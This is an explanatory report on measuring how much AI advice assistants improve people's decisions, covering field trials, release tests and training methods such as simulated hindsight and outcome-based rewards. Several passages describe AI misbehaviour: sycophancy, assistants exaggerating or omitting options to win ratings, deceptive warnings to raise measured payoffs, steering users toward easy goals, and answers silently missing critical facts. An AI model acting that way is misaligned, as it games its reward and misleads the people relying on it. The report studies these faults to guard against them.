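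### Cheaper outcomes, and when they mislead

As with the monsoon forecasts, changes in what people do are often easier to detect than changes in outcomes. At Penda Health, experts needed to review only 2,000 visits to find that the AI tool improved clinicians' treatment plans. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

An earlier Penda study had relied on such an intermediate outcome. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda Health, Nairobi County and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, diagnostic errors were 16 percent lower with the tool and treatment errors 13 percent lower. Fewer errors might be expected to improve patients' health, which the later trial measured directly.

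| Step | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Red alerts that experts rated mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Reliance | Red alerts that clinicians followed fully | 19.5% |
| Reliance | Red alerts that clinicians followed partly | 57.3% |
| Decision | Odds of a better-rated treatment plan | 1.71 times as high with the tool |
| Result | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without (no significant difference) |
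| Approval | Patients' median satisfaction score | 4 in both groups |

Clinicians seem not to have benefited from the tool as much as they could have. Most of its red alerts were sound, but the experts judged only 28.4 percent of clinicians' decisions about whether to follow them to be justified. The tool still improved treatment plans, but without a measurable benefit for patients. The trial may have been too small to detect one, since the researchers had designed it to detect treatment failure falling by half, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Another possible reason is that about 98 percent of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, so better plans could change the result for few of them. The improvement in treatment plans, an intermediate outcome, showed that clinicians made better decisions by the experts' standards, but it did not establish how much patients benefited.

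In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. The saving does not account for the cost of building and maintaining the software.

A trial can also miss an effect by measuring an outcome too early in the chain. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups in July 2026. One group learned the recent inflation rate, another talked to an AI for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and the last did neither. This design separates the effect of knowing about inflation from the effect of advice on what to do about it.

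Most people asked the AI about their household budget, and it generally told them to cut back. The conversations left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics largely unchanged, but changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. A trial that measured only people's answers to a quiz on inflation would have found almost no effect.

The change in spending does not show that households were better off, though. Someone who expects prices to rise may be right to buy a car now, and someone with high-interest debt may do better to pay it off. An evaluator would need to know each household's circumstances to tell whether cutting back was good advice.

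The tax chatbot raises a similar problem. Researchers can observe whether a household files an appeal, but the appeal saves money only if the household wins. Suppose an appeal takes two hours, which the owner values at $60, and a successful one saves $400. On average, each extra appeal gains the household $60 if 30 percent succeed, but loses it $20 if only 10 percent do. Some of the extra filers might otherwise have paid an agent, and the evaluator should count the fee they saved.

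An intermediate outcome can be a better measure than the final one when there is a reliable way to turn an action into an expected payoff. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their actual portfolios. Investors who adopted the assistant shifted 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks to index funds. Baldinger measured the benefit by "return loss," the expected return an investor gives up by diversifying poorly at a given level of risk. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. Actual returns over the same period would have depended heavily on which stocks happened to do well.

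Investors adopted the assistant at different times, and Baldinger compared how their portfolios changed. Adoption was not randomized, so some may have started using it because they had already decided to reorganize their savings. A trial that randomly invited investors to use the assistant and then measured return loss would combine a good outcome measure with a stronger comparison.

### When to follow up

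People who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o scored 0.09 lower on well-being immediately afterward than the hobby group, but the difference had almost disappeared two to three weeks later. Talking about a difficult problem may just be less pleasant than talking about a hobby. An evaluator who measured well-being only right after the conversations would have concluded that personal advice was worse for people than small talk.

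When to measure should depend on the decision being studied. An evaluator can record beliefs and intentions right after the advice, ask about actions once people have had a chance to act, and measure outcomes once they are known, such as after the ruling on a tax appeal or after a farmer's harvest. Penda's researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, which is long enough for most infections but probably too short to show the benefit of catching diabetes early.

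Evaluators should ask people what they did before reminding them of the advice. If a man asked an assistant about conflict with his boss, the evaluator can ask him a month later what he has done about it, and ask the comparison group the same question about their own problems. The evaluator should ask him whether he followed the assistant's suggestions only after he has answered. Bank, tax or medical records are better than answers to these questions because they don't depend on people's memory or wish to please.

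Participants often drop out of long follow-ups, and those who had a bad experience may be the first to leave. Luettgau and colleagues raised the pay from at least £12 an hour in the first session to £18 in the second, which probably helped them keep 95 percent of participants. Equal dropout rates in the two groups are reassuring but don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

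### When the model changes

A provider may replace a model before a trial lasting two harvests ends, so one option is to use a fixed version throughout. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, and the Penda researchers used one from May 2025 with fixed instructions. This makes clear what they tested, but most people may be using a better model by the time the results appear. The evaluator also has to make sure the provider will keep the old version running until the last participant has finished, unless the model's weights can be downloaded.

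The alternative is to let the assistant improve as it would for ordinary users. This does not bias the comparison if the evaluator measures both groups at the same times, but the result becomes an average over several versions. The evaluator should log which version each person used and when. To measure the effect of an update, the evaluator should give it to a random half of the villages with the assistant and to the rest a season later. Comparing farmers before and after the update would mix its effect with those of changes in weather and prices.

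Some updates change what the trial is testing. Digital Green has said it is preparing to connect FarmerChat to an AI agent that could compare fertilizer prices and arrange a purchase. If that happened during a trial, the later results would combine the value of advice with the value of help with buying. It would make sense to keep such a feature out of the trial or to randomize it separately.

The evaluator should decide in advance which errors require an immediate change, because safety fixes can't wait for the next season. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a second AI model checked every message and made GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. A later review found that 0.09 percent of messages might have contained harmful advice, and without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. The trial therefore tested GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users did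 not have.

When a new model comes out after the trial, the evaluator can send it the questions participants asked, if they agreed to this, and check how often it recommends a different action. If it rarely does, the trial's result is more likely to hold for the new model. If it often does, the evaluator can score the new recommendations with the payoffs from the trial before deciding whether to run another. This check takes little work, but it can't show how people would have replied to the new model or whether they would have trusted it as much.

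## Using decision value to train and select assistants

A developer can use decision value to choose between finished versions of an assistant or to train a new one. Choosing requires only one good measurement per version, but training requires a score for each of many thousands of answers, so the developer usually needs a quicker way to score answers than waiting to see how users' decisions turn out.

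### A release test that approval cannot override

The simplest rule is to reject a new version that lowers decision value on a fixed set of tasks, even if users prefer it. The developer specifies each task's actions, payoffs and comparison condition, and decides in advance the largest loss it will accept. It releases the new version only if the 95 percent range for the change in value rules out a larger loss.

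Suppose the tasks are used-car purchases and the developer would tolerate a loss of $25 per buyer. If real people use the two versions and their payoffs have a standard deviation of $850, the developer needs about 18,000 people per version to give an update exactly as good as the old version an 80 percent chance of passing.

Testing without people is much cheaper. The developer can test both versions on the same cars, work out what an ideal buyer would do with each answer, and compare the expected payoffs. If the difference per car has a standard deviation of $400, about 2,000 cars are enough. But this measures only potential value, so the developer still has to check with real users that the new answers are about as easy to use well as the old ones.

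A test set can also check whether answers contain the facts a good decision requires. For *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) wrote 100 everyday decisions with an AI's help and listed the critical facts for each. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to mention carbon monoxide. When the assistant's memory held only facts about the user's situation, five recent models left out a critical fact in 4 to 16 percent of answers. When the memory also said that the user preferred short, simple answers, they left one out in 12 to 64 percent, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Users who had asked for short answers might well approve of these incomplete ones.

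Developers will tune an assistant to any test they can see, so evaluators should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. Evaluators should also test important groups of users separately, because an average can hide a loss like the one among struggling business owners in Kenya, although each added group makes the test more expensive.

### Asking again after people have acted

A developer can ask users to rate advice after they have acted on it, then train a preference model to predict these later ratings. The model can then score new answers immediately. The developer should invite a random sample of users to give these ratings, since people who come back on their own probably differ from typical users.

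The main drawbacks are delay and missing answers. A rating of career advice may arrive two years later, after the developer has replaced the model that gave it. Some users will also stay pleased with bad advice, as the people who acted on false beliefs did in the data from Sharma and colleagues.

Later ratings may also favor caution, because people who hold back seldom learn what they missed. An assistant trained on these ratings could therefore learn to discourage people. Randomly assigning who gets the assistant would reveal this problem. For example, founders with the assistant would launch fewer good products than founders without it.

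### Showing raters the likely consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the delay by simulating what happens after the advice. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this:

1. The assistant advises a customer who can't see the products' features.
2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. Another model, called the world model, simulates the consequence, such as the customer finding that a new television lacks 8K resolution.
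4. A rater compares two such conversations, including their consequences, and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of advice that raters pick.

Ordinary training on approval leaves out the third step, so the rater has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating.

In the training experiments, the customers and raters were simulated too. Llama 3.1 70B played both and also served as the world model, while the assistants were the smaller Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each customer chose among three products and had one essential requirement. The payoff was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was:

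Payoff = price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ price paid

Liang and colleagues trained one Llama 2 assistant on 10,000 comparisons made without hindsight. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average payoff was −0.71, much worse than if they had bought nothing. Training with simulated hindsight raised the average payoff to 0.18. When the small assistant model also served as the world model, the payoff was still 0.12.

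The researchers then tested two Llama 3 assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
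| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between an assistant that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

The shop was easy to simulate because a table of product features determined whether each purchase was suitable, but no such table exists for a job offer. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no reason to mislead users, since the model's forecast doesn't depend on what the assistant told them. That removes the reward for exaggeration, but the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. If the world model is too optimistic about new products, the assistant will recommend too many launches.

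The assistant can also exploit what the simulation leaves out. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got what she needed, so a rater who saw only that outcome had no reason to object. Her purchase scored 0.81 under the payoff formula, while the cheaper model would have scored 1.

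Simulation takes less time than a field trial. For these small models, generating the data took more than two days and training took one or two days. Checking the world model against real outcomes for each kind of decision is harder.

### Rewarding forecasts when the outcome is known

A developer can do without raters altogether if events eventually show whether an answer was right. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability, p̂. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score:

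Reward = −(p̂ − y)²

Here y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If the true chance is p, the average reward is:

−(p̂ − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term comes from chance, which the model can't change. The first is highest when p̂ equals p, so an honest probability scores highest on average. For an event with a 30 percent chance, a forecast of 30 percent scores −0.21 on average and a forecast of zero scores −0.30. A single outcome can still give the worse forecast a higher score, so this training takes thousands of questions.

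The best version also learned from 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. It lowered the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, while OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Market prices were better than both, at 0.151, but the model's forecasts seem to have contained information that prices lacked. In a simulation that bet one share on each of 1,265 questions, the model made $52 and o1 made $39.

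Even with a sound reward, training sometimes went wrong. A standard algorithm scales the rewards for each question by how much they vary, which makes very large errors count for too little. With that algorithm, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100. Removing the scaling cut the share of these extreme forecasts to 7.9 percent, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and write sentence fragments. Turtel and colleagues reduced these problems by penalizing gibberish and answers without an explanation.

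*Future-as-Label* (2026) develops the same approach and suggests extending it from yes-or-no events to quantities and written outcomes. The approach relies on outcomes that the model's predictions don't affect, such as election results. A developer can therefore train on past elections instead of waiting for new ones, as long as the model has no prior information about who won.

Advice is harder to evaluate than a forecast because it changes what people do. Past records show what happened to a man who took a new job, but not what would have happened if an assistant had persuaded him to stay in his old one. A developer can reward the assistant for accurately forecasting whether such jobs last, which should make its advice better informed. To reward the advice itself, the developer needs a randomized trial or a decision where the payoff of every option is known, such as a choice between index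 funds.

The Brier score weights users with high and low cost-loss ratios equally, although few real users have high ratios. A developer training an assistant for fruit growers could give more weight to errors at low probabilities, because those errors are more likely to change a grower's decision.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report having changed

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. This policy is close to the release rule above, but its tests measure the model's behavior instead of users' decisions.

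In August 2025, OpenAI said that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not describe the new measures. It also said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than answer them.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations seeking guidance and 25 percent of those about relationships. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back as when they didn't. For training, the company wrote artificial relationship questions that imitated this pushback, had Claude answer each one twice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against Claude's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave.

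Anthropic then tested new models on real conversations that users had shared through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It chose conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic does not credit the whole improvement to the new training data.

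This is a sensible use of feedback, because a conversation can reveal a fault even if the user gave it a thumbs-up. But reducing sycophancy doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and proposes follow-up interviews to learn what happened next. The interviews would provide outcomes, but Anthropic would also need a comparison group to calculate decision value.

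### How rewarding results could go wrong

Developers who train on outcomes could neglect decisions whose results are hard to measure. Of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, 27 percent were about health, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about personal finance. A developer who rewarded only financial gains would neglect most of these. One safeguard is to limit the weight of outcome rewards in training and include the other subjects in the release test, scored by experts or on scales that users set beforehand.

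Rewarding an assistant for results also gives it an incentive to pressure people. Suppose car buyers follow only half of its warnings. If it tells them that a car with a 60 percent chance of a fault is almost certain to break down, they may follow every warning. The measured value would then double, even though the assistant lied. The exaggerated warnings would also scare off buyers for whom the car is still worth buying, such as a mechanic who can repair a gearbox cheaply.

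Pressure is more harmful when the developer has the payoffs wrong. A woman may want to live near her mother for reasons that no salary comparison includes, and an assistant rewarded for raising her income would push her to move away. The index-fund experiment showed how strongly a chatbot can steer people when instructed to. The developer should therefore score the assistant's stated probabilities against outcomes and fail it for deceiving users, even when the deception raises their payoffs.

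An assistant could also raise its success rate by steering people toward easy goals. Suppose a job seeker can apply for only one of two jobs. She has a 90 percent chance of getting a job she values at 50, or a 40 percent chance of getting one she values at 150. The harder application has the higher expected value, 60 against 45, but an assistant rewarded whenever a user gets the job she applied for would recommend the easier one.

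Rewarding the payoff instead of the success rate removes this incentive, as long as the user sets the scale before hearing any advice. The developer should also subtract the payoff that similar people achieve without the assistant. Good advice sometimes helps a user realize that she wants something else, so the developer should ask her for a second score afterward, as with the job offer.

### What approval still records

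Users can notice problems that outcome measures don't capture. Someone who has had a miscarriage may want to feel understood before she decides anything, and an assistant that goes straight to the treatment options has failed her even if she chooses well. Users also know whether they felt rushed or the assistant took over a choice they wanted to make themselves.

A rejection can also mean that the user couldn't check the advice. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program. The chance that the user accepts a change is:

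P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

ΔV is how much the change would improve the work, d is its size, and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to evaluate. ρ is how much this difficulty puts the user off, κ is how decisively she responds, and σ converts the result into a probability. In one illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, ΔV equals d, and g(d) equals d².

| Size of change | Chance of acceptance | Improvement if accepted | Expected improvement |
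|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 18% | 3 | 0.55 |

An assistant trained for acceptance would suggest the smallest of these changes, and one that considered only quality would suggest the largest, but the middle change does the most good. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, assistants that pursued only acceptance also did worse because they learned less about the user from her refusals. The simulations included no real users, but the result is a good reason to keep collecting approval data. When a user rejects good advice, the developer should find out whether she disagreed with it or couldn't tell whether it was right.

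### Measuring control over the choice

A developer can measure users' control over their decisions separately from payoffs and ratings, since an assistant can score well on both while reducing that control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. It uses 500 simulated messages for each behavior. OpenAI's o3 model scores each answer by starting from 10 points and deducting points for each listed fault.

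The results show that a developer's models can support user agency well in one way and poorly in another. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and averaged 59.5 percent on leaving important decisions to users, compared with 26.1 percent for OpenAI's and 17.8 percent for xAI's. But Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1 percent, on respecting unusual values. In those tests, a good assistant would help a user act on her values even if, for example, she cared more about palindromes than money. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings may have changed.

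The grading is also open to dispute. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while an individual rater's agreement with the other raters was 0.32. Some users would also rather get an immediate answer than a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to maximize the scores. An assistant trained that way might refuse to recommend anything, which would lower decision value for people who need a recommendation.

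The two aims are often compatible. An assistant can give the man with the job offer useful advice and still leave the choice to him. It can tell him that severance pay is worth asking for, and that with severance, accepting is better than staying if the new job has more than a 43 percent chance of lasting.

Cahyono tests for the narrower fault of picking an option without explaining the trade-off when the right choice depends on the user's values. The five models did this in at most 3 percent of answers when they had no information about the user's preferences, and in 3 to 38 percent when their stored memory showed that the user liked short, simple answers.

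Some people want an assistant to choose for them. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked replacing users' value judgments with its own, those users had nearly always asked for its verdict. A developer who forbids such answers also overrides the user's choice. It seems more reasonable for the assistant to give a recommendation when asked, along with the main reason someone might choose differently.

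### A scorecard for two versions

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a friendlier version of its car-buying assistant. The developer randomly assigns 2,000 buyers to each version. As before, a buyer gains $1,000 from a sound car and loses $2,000 from a faulty one. One car in five is faulty, and buyers without advice buy every car. The developer also runs separate tests for missing facts and for choices that depend on the user's values. All the figures are invented.

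| Measure | Current version | Friendlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 74% | 82% |
| "I felt understood," out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Cars flagged out of 100 | 25 | 10 |
| Faulty cars among those flagged | 15 | 6 |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 85 | 82 |
| Potential value per buyer | $200 | $80 |
| Warnings followed | 80% | 90% |
| Realized value per buyer | $160 | $72 |
| Answers missing a critical fact without saying so | 6% | 15% |
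| Value-dependent choices made for the user | 20% | 5% |

Users prefer the friendlier version, and it makes fewer choices for them. But it lowers realized value by $88 per buyer, with a 95 percent range from $28 to $148. Even a $28 loss is more than the $25 the developer was willing to tolerate, so the friendlier version fails the release test.

Feeling understood is also a benefit, and the developer could ask buyers how much they value it. It would have to be worth about $88 per buyer to offset the worse decisions.

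The result also depends on who the users are. Mechanics who lose only $500 on a faulty car should ignore both versions, because each warning they follow costs them $100 on average. If they follow as many warnings as other buyers do, the current version costs each mechanic an average of $20 and the friendlier one $9. The current version is still better overall unless nearly 90 percent of users are mechanics.

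The scorecard also shows that the friendlier version gives too few warnings. Buyers already follow 90 percent of the warnings it gives, and following all of them would raise its value only to $80. If the developer combined the friendlier version's manner with the current version's warnings, and buyers followed 90 percent of them, the advice would be worth $180 per buyer, more than either version. The developer would have to test that combination too, since buyers may be more willing to follow the friendlier version's warnings partly because it gives fewer of them.
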